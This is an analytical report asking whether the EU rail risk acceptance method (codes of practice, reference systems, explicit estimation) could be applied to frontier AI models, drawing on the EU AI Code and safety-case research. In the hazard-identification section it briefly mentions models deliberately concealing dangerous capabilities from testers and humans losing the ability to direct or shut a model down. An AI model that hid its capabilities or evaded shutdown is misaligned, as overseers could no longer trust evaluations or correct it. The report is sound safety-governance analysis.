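# The European rail risk acceptance principles and whether they can be applied to frontier AI models

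## How European rail law decides that a change is safe enough

A risk acceptance principle is a rule for deciding whether the risk from a particular hazard is acceptable. European rail law recognises three alternative principles. A railway may follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard. It may compare the new system with a reference system, an existing one that has proved acceptably safe in use. Or it may estimate the risk itself and compare the result with a criterion, which the law calls explicit risk estimation. These principles form the core of the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment (the rail method), which applies to anyone who changes the railway system in an EU member state. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), amended in 2015, sets out the method.

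Developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time) face the same kind of decision, because someone has to judge whether a new system's risks are acceptable before it goes into use. Whether the rail routes could be used for that judgement depends on the conditions each route sets for its use. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a different sort of document from a rail code of practice, so this report calls it the "EU AI Code".

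### Why the method exists

For most of the twentieth century, each European railway answered to one state, whose engineers had their own way of showing that a locomotive or a signal was safe. A manufacturer that had satisfied one country's authority could need a new case, built by a different method, for the next. The European Commission considered the lack of a common approach one of the obstacles to opening up the rail market. It introduced a common process for identifying hazards, judging risks and recording the evidence, so that an assessment made in one member state can be accepted in the others. Under the regulation, an assessor in a second country may not call into question the report on a system that has already gone through the process, provided that the system runs under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and the acceptance criteria are equivalent. Companies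 can keep their own risk assessment tools if these are compatible with the common process and appear in an approved safety management system or a recognised standard.

The law took eleven years to reach its present form. The Railway Safety Directive of 2004 (Directive 2004/49/EC) called for common safety methods, to be introduced gradually. It also required railways to have procedures for assessing risk whenever new material or a change in operating conditions brought new risks. Regulation 352/2009 set out the first common version of those procedures. It applied to technical changes from July 2010 and to all others from July 2012, according to *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)*, a survey for the European Union Agency for Railways (Jovicic, 2018). By October 2010 the Commission had asked the Agency for a revision, partly to settle who was qualified to act as an independent assessor.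 Regulation 402/2013 followed in April 2013 and replaced the earlier text on 21 May 2015. Less than two months later, Regulation 2015/1136 amended it, rewording the provision on when estimation applies and setting harmonised design targets, which are maximum failure rates for functions whose failure can lead directly to deaths. A new safety directive replaced the 2004 one in 2016, but the method stayed in use.

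The Commission did not attribute any of the routes to a particular country. It noted only that all three had worked in railways, other modes of transport and other industries. Even so, similar national approaches are easy to recognise.

The code-of-practice route broadly matches German law, which has long treated railway installations and vehicles as safe if they comply with the federal construction and operating ordinance and, where it has no provision, with the recognised rules of engineering. An engineer who departs from those rules has to show at least the same safety. The reference-system route resembles the French principle of GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), also called GAMAB ("at least as good"), which requires a new or modified system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The European version compares particular hazards, so a railway can use it for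 some of them and not for others. Explicit estimation closely resembles British practice. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 obliges employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and after privatisation in the 1990s British railways had to submit safety cases, which often quantified the frequency and severity of accidents.

### From system definition to signed declaration

Suppose an infrastructure manager, the company that runs the tracks and signals, wants to replace the attendant at a level crossing with automatic barriers and a new kind of obstacle detector. Under the rail method, this company is the proposer, the organisation that wants to make the change and is responsible for assessing its risk. Train operators, maintenance companies and manufacturers can also be proposers. The change may be technical, operational or organisational. The full process applies only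 if the change is significant. Where no national rule defines significance, the proposer decides by expert judgement, using six criteria that include novelty and complexity. If the change is not significant, the proposer only has to keep documents that justify that decision.

The proposer starts by defining the system: what the crossing is for, what functions and parts it has (people included), where its boundary runs, how it connects with other systems and what environment it will operate in. The definition also covers existing safety measures and the assumptions that set the limits of the assessment. If the proposer has assumed that only a few heavy lorries a day will use the road, they should record this, because the conclusions may not hold if the road later becomes a haulage route.

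The next step is to identify hazards, which the European Commission defined as conditions that could lead to an accident, such as a raised barrier with a train approaching. A competent team with wide-ranging expertise has to find every reasonably foreseeable hazard in the system as a whole and at its interfaces. Each goes into the hazard record, which also lists the measures that control the hazards and who is responsible for those measures. The team needs only enough detail to show where a safety measure will control the risk.

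The experts may class a risk as broadly acceptable if it is so small that a further safety measure would be unreasonable. A technician pinching a finger in the door of the equipment cabinet is probably an example. Nobody has to analyse such a hazard further, but it stays in the record with a justification that an outside assessor can check. Because small risks add up, the experts must also take care that all the broadly acceptable risks together stay within a defined proportion of the overall risk. The regulation gives no figure for that proportion.

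The proposer picks one of three routes for each remaining hazard, so a single change can use all three. Risk is the frequency of harmful accidents and incidents combined with the severity of the harm. Safety is freedom from *unacceptable* risk, so a system can be legally safe and still have accidents. A risk acceptance criterion is the standard for judging whether an estimated risk is acceptable. It marks the level at which nobody has to take immediate action to reduce the risk further.

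Taking a route also identifies measures that could make the risk acceptable, such as a longer warning time or a second sensor. The measures that the proposer selects become safety requirements that the system must meet. Another company may have to meet some of these requirements. For example, if train drivers must approach the crossing more slowly, the train operator has to instruct them, and the proposer may transfer the hazard to that operator. The hazard counts as controlled only when the operator has itself evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution.

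Each organisation then demonstrates that it has fulfilled its requirements. If a measure is inadequate or a new hazard is found, the proposer reassesses the risk. This repeats until the system meets all its requirements and no reasonably foreseeable hazard remains to be considered.

An assessment body, independent of the people who did the work, checks how the proposer applied the method and what resulted, and writes a report. The proposer, which is the organisation that wanted the change, then signs a declaration that it has brought all identified hazards and their associated risks under acceptable control. Some changes, such as a new vehicle, also need authorisation from the national safety authority, but most of the responsibility stays with the proposer throughout. Once the crossing is in service, the company that operates it keeps the hazard record up to date.

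### One level crossing, three routes

The proposer can use a code of practice to show that a risk is acceptable, but only if the code is relevant to the hazard and either widely recognised in the railway domain or acceptable to the assessor. For example, anyone who repairs the barrier motors could get an electric shock. Standards for railway electrical installations cover this hazard in detail, so the proposer can wire the crossing to those standards, enter them in the hazard record as safety requirements and regard the risk as acceptable.

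The barriers themselves might come down too late. If the same barriers, lights and warning times have worked well for years at another crossing, with similar traffic and on a similar line, the proposer can use that crossing as its reference system. It can then derive the requirements for the new crossing from the old one's safety analyses or record.

The obstacle detector is harder to assess because no standard covers the ways it could miss a stalled car, and no railway has used one before. The proposer therefore has to carry out an explicit risk estimation. This means working out how often the detector would fail with a car on the line, what harm a collision would cause, and whether the combination meets a criterion derived from EU law or national rules. The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or both.

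The first two routes let the proposer rely on a judgement that others have already made. The electrical standard specifies how much insulation is enough, and years of service showed that the older crossing was tolerable. Only the third route requires the proposer to estimate how large the risk is. For hazards covered by a code of practice, the European Commission explicitly waived further analysis.

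### Whether the routes have an order

Recital 11 of the regulation makes the proposer responsible for choosing which principle to use. Point 2.1.4 of Annex I, which contains the process, allows the use of one or more of the principles and requires the assessment body to refrain from imposing any of them. Point 2.5.1, in its 2015 wording, requires explicit estimation for hazards that neither of the other two principles covers. Some consultancies describe a stricter process, in which the proposer looks first for a code of practice, then for a reference system, and estimates only as a last resort.

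That last provision makes the fixed sequence plausible. Two others lend it some support, since they oblige the proposer to analyse whether codes of practice and similar systems cover its hazards. But they don't oblige the proposer to use either, and no provision puts codes ahead of reference systems. If a code fails to make a risk acceptable, the proposer may turn to either of the other routes, and the same is true if a comparison with a reference system fails. No provision forbids estimation where a code exists, either. Point 2.5.4 says the proposer "shall not be obliged" to estimate a risk that a code or a reference system has already made acceptable, which suggests that it may still choose to.

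The provisions are therefore consistent without any ranking of the three principles. The proposer may choose any principle that can be applied to a hazard, but it must estimate the risk explicitly if neither a code of practice nor a reference system can be used.

The fixed sequence does, however, describe proposers' incentives quite accurately. A proposer that controls every hazard through codes of practice can limit the process to checking that the codes are relevant, looking for deviations from them, completing the paperwork and getting the independent assessment. The Commission intended this reduction in work to keep the process proportionate, but estimation doesn't offer it. The easier routes may be unavailable for something new, though, and the Commission observed that proposers often use estimation for complex or innovative changes.

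### What railways do with the method

The best evidence on practice is the Agency's 2018 survey, though it gives no percentages for how often each of the three routes is used. According to Jovicic, the sector prefers codes of practice, uses reference systems to some extent and rarely uses explicit estimation, which most of those concerned think takes the most knowledge, effort and money. Estimation remains the preferred route for signalling and train control, and for innovative technical solutions. Proposers also usually estimate the risk wherever a system deviates from a code. Most of this estimation seems to rest on expert judgement. Two respondents put the split at 90% qualitative and 10% quantitative; the others gave no figure.

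The survey has a narrow base. The Agency sent its questionnaire to 115 bodies in late 2017, and 38 had replied by the time it stopped extending the deadline in September 2018. About half of the national safety authorities did not reply, although the law obliged them to help. The Agency surveyed regulators, certifiers and assessment bodies but not railway companies, so its evidence about the companies is second-hand. Of the 38 respondents, 21 were assessment bodies. Many of these are firms that sell the assessments they say proposers try to avoid, so their complaints deserve slightly less weight. However, some authorities that had not replied later told the Agency that the picture in their countries was no different.

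Most changes never reach any of the three routes, because proposers class only 2 to 5% of changes as significant. According to Jovicic, companies call almost everything non-significant to avoid the formal process and the cost of an assessor, and they usually justify this poorly or not at all. Evidence about the routes therefore comes from a small share of changes, most of them technical.

Proposers tend to make mistakes when they rely on a code of practice or a reference system, because the work looks easy. They often apply a well-known standard without verifying that it is relevant to the hazard, or use a reference system without checking that it would still qualify for approval today. Many also fail to link the code or the reference system to a hazard in the hazard record. These checks entitle a proposer to skip the analysis, and without them a risk can appear in the file as accepted when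 nobody has looked at it. A railway that relies on an existing rule may also end up with burdensome operating restrictions where a technical improvement could have prevented the problem.

Jovicic reports that many companies do the assessment at the end of a project, to justify choices they have already made, and that some produce backdated "cosmetic documents" to satisfy the law. By then the design is frozen and an assessor can do little except agree or disagree. System definitions are often incomplete, and some proposers leave whole parts of the system out of the assessment without explanation.

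Despite this, the Agency saw no need for an urgent revision. It reasoned that the companies that understood the method had good results with it, and that the rest had not yet had time to learn. It estimated that no more than 10 to 15% of train operators, infrastructure managers and maintenance companies understood it, with a higher share among manufacturers, who had long experience with a similar industry standard. This is decent evidence that the method works for companies that understand it, but much weaker evidence that it works as a regulation, because a regulation also has to work for the companies that don't.

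### The review of the method

By 2025 the Agency did want a revision. Michiels and Spanhoff (2025), in *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, set out its thinking on five common safety methods after four workshops with authorities and industry. They judged that the conclusions of the 2018 survey still mostly held, and that after twenty years of EU legislation the sector was still struggling to move from following rules to managing risks. Even so, they proposed keeping the Annex I process, which includes the three routes, unchanged.

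Michiels and Spanhoff wanted clearer guidance on which changes are significant, though without numerical thresholds, and explicit attention to single-point failures, where one fault is enough to cause a major accident. Their largest suggestion was to apply the process to everyday railway operations as well as to changes. Many companies currently use one risk assessment process for significant changes and another for everything else, and Michiels and Spanhoff thought a common process would be easier to understand. It would also weaken the incentive to label changes as non-significant, because the label would no longer decide whether the process applied.

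The Commission brought a draft mandate for the review to the member states in February 2026. Transportstyrelsen's *Rapport möte nr 108 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet inom järnväg* (2026), the Swedish transport agency's account of the EU rail committee's meeting, gives the aim as improving and simplifying the existing rules without starting afresh. The Commission proposed giving the Agency two years for the work. Participants saw the task very differently. One member state wanted frequency tables and thresholds set at Union level, so that operators and national authorities would no longer choose their own. OTIF, the intergovernmental organisation for international rail transport, suggested that companies that share a risk should be able to assess it together, and gave the digital automatic coupler for freight wagons as an example.

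On 24 June 2026 the committee gave the mandate a favourable opinion by consensus (Transportstyrelsen, *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet*, 2026). One member state had feared that the phrase "harmonised process" would require every company to use the same risk assessment process. The Commission answered that it meant to harmonise only the basic principles for identifying, analysing, evaluating and controlling risks.

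The committee endorsed an instruction to review the methods but did not change the text of the regulation. The Agency still has to write its recommendation, which would arrive in 2028 under the proposed timetable, and the Commission then has to turn it into law. So in late 2026, Regulation 402/2013 still applies as the Commission amended it in 2015, including all three routes.

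## Describing a frontier model as a system with hazards

All three principles start from a defined system and a list of its hazards. Without these, a railway can't tell whether a code of practice is relevant, whether another system is similar, or which failures to include in a risk estimate. The developer of a frontier model would have the same problem. No published work appears to apply the rail method to such a model, so this section compares the rail conditions with AI documents directly.

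The most useful of those documents is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the EU AI Code). Developers that sign the code commit to identifying a model's systemic risks before putting the model on the market. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

### Filling in the system definition

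Point 2.1.2 of Annex I lists what the definition must cover, from the system's purpose to the assumptions behind the assessment. Suppose a developer tries to work through that list for a new general-purpose model. The developer will run the model on its own servers and offer it to the public as a chat service and to other companies as a component for their software.

The elements and safety measures are fairly easy to describe. The elements include the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour), the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the staff who investigate abuse. The filters are also safety measures, as is the training that makes the model refuse certain requests. Signatories of the EU AI Code already have to report much of this, including which versions they offer and which principles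 they intend the model to follow.

A frontier model's purpose is harder to define. A level crossing exists to let road users over the line without a train hitting them, and that short statement excludes many other uses. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a general-purpose model as one that its makers create without explicitly considering the final system it will be part of. The developer could say the purpose is to help users with lawful tasks, but this excludes very little. The EU AI Code instead calls for a description of how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it, which is closer to a forecast than to a statement of purpose.

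A model's functions are similarly hard to list. An engineer can list the functions of a crossing, which are to detect a train, warn road users, lower the barriers and check for obstacles. A model could be said to have one function, turning an input into an output, but that is too general to analyse. Otherwise, it has as many functions as there are tasks that users think of, and nobody will have tried some of those tasks before release.

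The system boundary is hard to draw because the EU AI Code applies to models and not to the systems that contain them. Even so, signatories should consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Rail law similarly requires the proposer, under point 1.2.7, to cover the system's integration into the whole railway, however narrowly it has defined the system. But a railway has documented tracks, written rules and identifiable neighbouring companies, while a model goes into whatever its customers build. The developer has to describe those systems only as far as it is aware of them.

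The model's technical interfaces are simple. It takes in text, images or sound and produces text or commands. After release, however, a customer can connect it to an email account or a payment system, which gives it an interface the developer never examined. Point 2.1.2 also covers the system's environment. It mentions heat, shocks, vibration and electromagnetic interference, all of which a data centre can control. It also mentions operational use, where most of a model's risk arises, and the developer knows only part of how the model is used.

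The developer can write down assumptions, for example that no customer will let the model operate industrial machinery without human approval. Rail law does something similar for technical equipment. The conditions for installing the equipment safely go into the hazard record, and the organisation that must demonstrate safe integration takes them over. Carmakers have the "safety element out of context", a component that engineers analyse independently of its use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, report from experience that such analysis is difficult even for an electric motor. It has to cover cars with a motor at every wheel, cars with one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, and cars that drive only the rear wheels. A general-purpose model can be arranged in far more ways than a motor, and customers keep inventing new ones.

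A developer could therefore write something under every heading of the system definition, and an assessor could check the entries on elements, safety measures and technical interfaces. But a system definition is meant to limit the assessment, and the entries on purpose, functions and operational use would hardly do that, even if they were true. The definition becomes workable if the developer narrows it to one service, such as a customer support assistant with a fixed set of tools, though the assessment then covers only that service.

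### Whether a release is significant

Article 4 sets no weights or thresholds for the six criteria that decide whether a change is significant and so needs the full rail process. The table applies them to two invented releases, both hosted on the developer's own servers. One is a new flagship, more capable than anything on the market. The other is a minor update to an existing model, which gets some extra training to follow formatting instructions better.

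| Criterion | New flagship | Minor update |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence: the credible worst case, allowing for barriers outside the system | Possibly many deaths, for example if the model helps someone to carry out a biological attack | As bad as for the existing model, because the update leaves its capabilities in place |
| Novelty, for the sector and for the organisation | High for both | Low |
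| Complexity of the change | High, because nobody can fully explain the model's behaviour from its parts | Easy to describe, but extra training can have side effects |
| Inability to monitor the change and intervene | Low to moderate: the developer sees the queries but not everything customers do with the answers | The same |
| Inability to revert to the earlier system | Low: the developer can return users to the old model | Low |
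| Additionality: earlier changes that the proposer did not judge significant | Makes no difference, because the release is significant anyway | Depends on what has changed since the last full assessment |

The flagship is clearly a significant change. The update probably isn't, if it is the first since the last full assessment. But if significance depended only on the consequences of failure, every update to a frontier model would need a full assessment.

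Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil in March 2024, that information about pathogens was already easy to find and that the hard part of a biological attack was everything else, including obtaining the materials, working with live cultures and spreading the result. In rail terms, these difficulties are barriers outside the system that make the worst case less credible. However, they become weaker as models get better at helping with practical work, so a developer would have to check the argument again for each flagship.

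Additionality stops a proposer from passing off a large change as many small ones. Suppose a developer releases ten updates, each raising the model's score on a test of hacking skill by two points. No update looks important compared with the version before it. Under Recital 10, however, the proposer is to consider all safety-related changes to the same part of the system since it last went through the full process. The tenth update therefore counts as part of a 20-point change. If the total is significant, the full process applies and the count then restarts.

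The rule counts only safety-related changes towards the total, so a developer that sees a formatting update as irrelevant to safety can leave it out. That judgement would be risky for a model, since the EU AI Code gives further training as an example of how capabilities can change materially. The Code's signatories must update their report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed since the last report, so developers can't ignore changes simply because each was small. But unlike rail law, the provision on updates does not require developers to add those changes up.

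Reversibility depends heavily on who holds the weights. If a hosted model proves dangerous, the developer can switch its servers back to the earlier model. The EU AI Code relies on this kind of control when it requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and withdrawal only stops new downloads from the developer. A copy doesn't include the filters on the developer's servers, and whoever holds it may be able to train away the model's refusals.

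Publishing the weights also makes monitoring harder. AI Snake Oil called the ability to monitor queries a notable potential safety advantage of closed models, because an investigator can examine hundreds of queries from one account together. For public weights, the developer has to rely on methods such as watching software repositories, known malware and online forums. A minor update that is insignificant for a hosted model could therefore be significant for a public one. But if the previous version was already public, the update adds only the risk from what it changes.

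Hosting doesn't guarantee reversibility either. Switching a model off doesn't undo the help users have already received from it, and a thief who copies the weights has the same permanent access as someone who downloads them. The risk of theft is a good reason for the EU AI Code to require developers to protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them, though the Code exempts models less capable than one already available for download.

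### When the search for hazards may stop

Under point 2.1.7, the search for hazards may stop when no reasonably foreseeable ones remain to be considered. The proposer has to prove that its team searched systematically and missed nothing reasonably foreseeable, but does not have to prove that no other hazard exists.

This is a realistic demand for a level crossing. McDermid and colleagues describe a common technique, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers combine each function with guidewords such as "omission", "commission" and "too much". For the function of lowering the barriers, the team would ask what happens if they stay up, if they come down on top of a car, or if they come down too far. Once the team has applied every guideword to every function, it has a good reason to stop. Past accidents supply hazards that the exercise may have missed.

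A general-purpose model has no such list. McDermid and colleagues point out that deviations can be defined for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough to say what the system is deviating from. The post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* draws the stronger conclusion that if nobody has specified what a model must and must not do, testing can't show that it is safe, however many known failures the testers look for. An engineer can test a metal rod because its specification gives the load, the temperature range and the length of time it must withstand.

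One commenter correctly objected that a rod is just as strong whether or not a standard for it exists, but an assessor still needs a standard to judge whether the rod is strong enough. The post's premise has also become weaker, because the EU AI Code requires signatories to specify the principles a model should follow, how it should prioritise instructions and which topics it should refuse to help with. A tester can now show that a model has broken its specification, but such a specification still does not list every situation in which breaking it would be dangerous.

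A developer doesn't have to list every harmful answer, because point 2.2.5 requires only enough detail to show where safety measures will act. If the same filter and account checks control all requests for help with writing malware, the developer can treat those requests as one hazard.

### How the EU AI Code identifies risks

Signatories have to consider four specified systemic risks for every model:

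- The model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents more likely or more harmful.
- Humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- People could use the model to manipulate large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Developers must also compile their own list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They draw on evidence such as incidents, near misses and information about similar models, and on a long appendix of risk sources. These sources, which range from the ability to evade human oversight to the number of users, work a little like HAZOP guidewords. Developers then write scenarios for each systemic risk and test the model. The tests must include an open-ended search for unexpected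 behaviour, and developers continue to monitor the model after release.

This process covers less than the rail method because it leaves out risks that are not systemic. For example, a rail engineer would want to list the hazard of a model giving one patient the wrong dose of a medicine, but this would not normally be a systemic risk.

Within its scope, there is a good case that the process could satisfy the rail stopping rule. Rail law also requires only foreseeable hazards to be identified, and the EU AI Code combines a fixed minimum list with a search for others. That search extends beyond the bare model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that providers have to draw out a model's capabilities in practice, including when other systems integrate it. It also finds that the Code's listed sources of risk fit AI agents fairly closely, since they include learning new tasks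 and colluding with other AI systems. If a new hazard appears later, the developer has to reassess, much as a railway would.

Developers' published commitments are much less encouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification was 16%, and a developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 47%. Most scored close to zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrated on set categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Developers may do more in practice than their policies promise, and a signatory that carries out the open-ended testing properly should do better. But an assessor who had only these policies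 could not conclude that the search for risks was complete.

A second difficulty is that the usual categories may not be hazards in the engineering sense. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), every policy the evaluation group studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help develop biological weapons or replicate itself. McDermid and colleagues argue that such capabilities are neither hazards nor failure modes. They compare these capabilities to the uncontained failure of an aircraft engine, which can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

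This objection is partly about vocabulary, since a public service that can help someone make a weapon arguably meets rail law's broad definition of a hazard. The practical problem is the level of detail. Point 2.2.5 requires enough detail to show where a safety measure would act. "Cyber offence" is too broad for that, but a scenario in which a criminal uses a stolen account to scan hospital networks is specific enough. The EU AI Code requires scenarios but leaves their number and detail to what is "appropriate", so whether a developer's list meets the rail standard depends on how well the developer writes the scenarios.

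Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that safety engineers always begin by defining the system and its context, and that nobody has settled which hazardous events to identify for frontier AI. One influential proposal counts only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, which engineers already recognise as a hazard, would then count as one only if the expected damage were large enough, and who would decide. Rail law avoids this problem by requiring every reasonably foreseeable hazard to be recorded before its size is judged.

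Finally, a model may deliberately conceal dangerous capabilities from testers, which Stelling and colleagues list among the ways AI differs from older industries. A level crossing can have hidden faults, but it doesn't behave better during an inspection. The possibility of concealment weakens any claim, based on tests alone, that all hazards have been identified.

### Models or applications

Some critics think it is a mistake to assess a model for hazards at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (AI Snake Oil) use phishing as an example. A phishing email can look like any other message about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the page or attachment it leads to, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that, with a few exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, questions about safety make sense only in a specified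 context.

McDermid and colleagues reach a similar view from engineering. They hold that nobody can assess a system's benefit or risk outside its application. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses on frail people. In a factory, the main protection may be a way to disable the robot before maintenance begins. A model that can acquire computing resources by itself could do great harm, or it could use them only to produce a lot of cat pictures.

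*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. This is sensible, but where to put a safety measure is a slightly different question from what the risk depends on. Fitting a lock at the factory may be the best way to prevent burglary, even if the risk of burglary depends on where the house is. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* offers a better counterexample. The commenter agrees that, with some exotic exceptions, only applications can be unsafe, but thinks early tests of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 showed that it was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways in *any* system that was not already dangerous. Such a result can hold across many applications if a model lacks an ability altogether, but it is less useful for models that have the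 ability.

The dispute looks smaller once the supposedly context-free risks are described in detail. Habli and colleagues point out that a typical capability threshold, on helping a non-expert to develop a known biological threat, already implies that the model serves as a publicly accessible source of knowledge. That role is an application, though a very broad one. They propose a safety case in which the argument about the model is one module within a larger argument about the system around it. Rail law could accommodate this split, with the developer as proposer for its own chat service and a hospital as proposer for a diagnostic tool that uses the same model.

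The assessment is still difficult when it is moved to the application. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, warn that the complexity of general-purpose AI can exceed the limits of established, context-specific methods, even in clinical assistants and self-driving cars. Moving the assessment also works only if someone is responsible for the application. A hospital could agree to take over a hazard, as a train operator can under rail law. A member of the public who opens the chat service or downloads the weights has not agreed to this, so the developer remains responsible for the hazards of direct use.

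## Acceptance by following a code of practice

Once a developer has a list of hazards, it could look for a code of practice that already controls some of them. In rail, this could be a European standard for cables or one railway's instructions for clamping a set of points. Annex I (points 2.3.1 to 2.3.8) determines which codes a proposer may rely on and how much work this saves.

### What makes a code usable

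When the proposer checks whether codes cover its hazards, as point 2.3.1 requires, each code has to meet three conditions (point 2.3.2):

- The railway sector widely recognises it. If not, the proposer has to justify the code and the assessment body has to accept it.
- It is relevant to controlling the particular hazard in the particular system.
- Assessment bodies can obtain it on request.

Even binding law has to be relevant in this sense. For example, a level crossing that complies with every electrical rule in force can still lower its barriers onto a car. The EU's technical specifications for interoperability set mandatory requirements for trains, tracks and signals, but a proposer may treat them as codes of practice only for hazards they help to control. National rules have to meet all three conditions.

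A proposer can show that a code is relevant by pointing to similar cases in which it successfully controlled the hazard. The European Commission made this evidence sufficient but did not require it or accident statistics. It probably relied on wide recognition instead, since engineers tend to abandon a rule that keeps failing. A code without wide recognition needs a justification, and the obvious one is a record of success.

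### What the proposer may leave out

If a code meets the conditions, the associated risk counts as acceptable under point 2.3.5 and needs no further analysis, but the proposer still has to demonstrate that it has followed the code.

Point 2.2.6 also shortens the search for hazards. A proposer that relies on a code may limit hazard identification to verifying that the code is relevant and finding any deviations from it. For example, the standard for the crossing's barrier motors already covers how a technician could get a shock. The proposer's team only has to check that the standard applies to this kind of motor and look for differences, such as an equipment cabinet that floods every winter when the standard assumes a dry one.

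A proposer can deviate from a code and still rely on it, but must demonstrate that its alternative is at least as safe as full compliance (point 2.3.6). If the code isn't enough by itself, the proposer adds measures using another risk acceptance principle (point 2.3.7). Point 2.3.8 allows the shortest version of the process for changes in which codes control every hazard, and Article 18 required the EU's rail agency to analyse how proposers had used this version.

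These concessions are safe only if the code's drafters did the work that the proposer now skips. If they overlooked a hazard, the shortened search is likely to overlook it too.

### Software checked against signalling principles

A British example shows what following a code involves for software. An interlocking is equipment that stops signallers setting up conflicting train movements, for instance by holding points in place until a train has passed. British Rail and two suppliers developed a computer-based version, Solid State Interlocking, in the 1980s, and it became the most common computer-based type on Britain's main lines. Every installation runs the same core software, but each area also has its own program of rules for the local points and signals. A mistake in that program could let points move under a train.

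Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, describe SafeCap, a tool that checks interlocking programs by mathematical proof. They consider it almost hopeless to prove directly that a program can never allow a collision or a derailment, because too much depends on things outside the program. For example, drivers occasionally misjudge their braking and pass a red signal, and staff sometimes bring two trains into contact deliberately to couple them.

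SafeCap instead checks each program against 55 signalling principles, which experts have written into standards such as Network Rail's company standard on interlocking. One principle requires the system to confirm, before it moves a set of points, that every section of track over those points is clear. The tool turns each principle into a property that must hold when the interlocking starts. For each possible update of the system, it then assumes that the property held beforehand and tries to prove that the property still holds afterwards. If every proof succeeds, the property always holds.

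This makes the task manageable. An interlocking could in principle reach about 2<sup>2,000</sup> states, far too many to examine. But with around 50 properties and typically 10,000 updates, SafeCap has only about half a million small statements to prove. The slowest of three recent projects took 265 seconds.

By 2022 the team had verified 26 interlockings from several suppliers. In six trials the tool consistently found known errors, some of them planted, in minutes, while manual checking would take weeks. Some of the violations it reported were intentional, such as letting a train couple to the front of another, or letting a train shunt back and forth in a siding without the signaller's involvement. Under point 2.3.6, these look like deviations from a code, so the designer would have to show equal safety by other means.

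Iliasov and colleagues were building a safety case under the rail method so that SafeCap could replace some manual checks. They judged this to be a significant change, partly because the tool is novel and could miss a serious error. The safety case uses explicit risk assessment for the tool's own hazards, such as misreading a program, and the code-of-practice route for the signalling principles. This means nobody has to calculate how often trains would collide on a railway that follows all 55 principles.

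The engineers have to show that each mathematical property faithfully expresses the written principle, which they do by tracing it to clauses in the standards. They also need to know that the equipment on site matches the plans. For example, if the plans show two sets of points that always move together, the points on site must be wired that way.

### Where a rail code gets its authority

Iliasov and colleagues base their confidence in the principles on expert review, risk assessment and operating experience over more than two centuries of railway history. Many of the principles make sense only in light of past failures. For example, signalling engineers keep a stretch of track, called an overlap, clear beyond a red signal because drivers sometimes stop too late. A designer who provides the overlap doesn't need to know how often this happens.

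Accidents have also made good practice compulsory. In June 1889 part of an excursion train ran backwards down a slope near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit the train behind, killing about 80 people. Within months Parliament gave the Board of Trade power to make passenger railways adopt block working (which keeps a train out of a section of line until the one ahead has left it), the interlocking of points with signals, and continuous brakes. Many companies already used these measures, and the accident showed what could happen without them.

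A rule based on such lessons works only while the technology stays similar enough for them to remain true. Railway technology mostly does. The interlockings that SafeCap checks, for example, use a design from the 1980s. Rules also work better for railways because most rail hazards don't adapt to them, whereas someone who wants a model to write malware will try another wording if the first one fails.

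Codes of practice are poorly suited to frontier models because developers replace the models within months, many of the hazards involve people who adapt, and the worst outcomes have no accident record to learn from. But a code only has to control one hazard, so a document that can't guarantee a model's overall safety might still be useful for some hazards. The rail conditions suggest four questions about each candidate code: does it name a hazard, does it prescribe a control, does anyone have evidence that the control works, and do people other than its author recognise it?

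### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

Harmonised standards have the strongest legal position. European standards bodies draft them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The law firm CMS explains that this presumption is rebuttable, so authorities can still question whether a company complies.

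In late 2026 this system was only beginning to work for AI. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard supporting the AI Act. The standard took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) shows that the Act, as amended in 2026, will apply in full in 2028.

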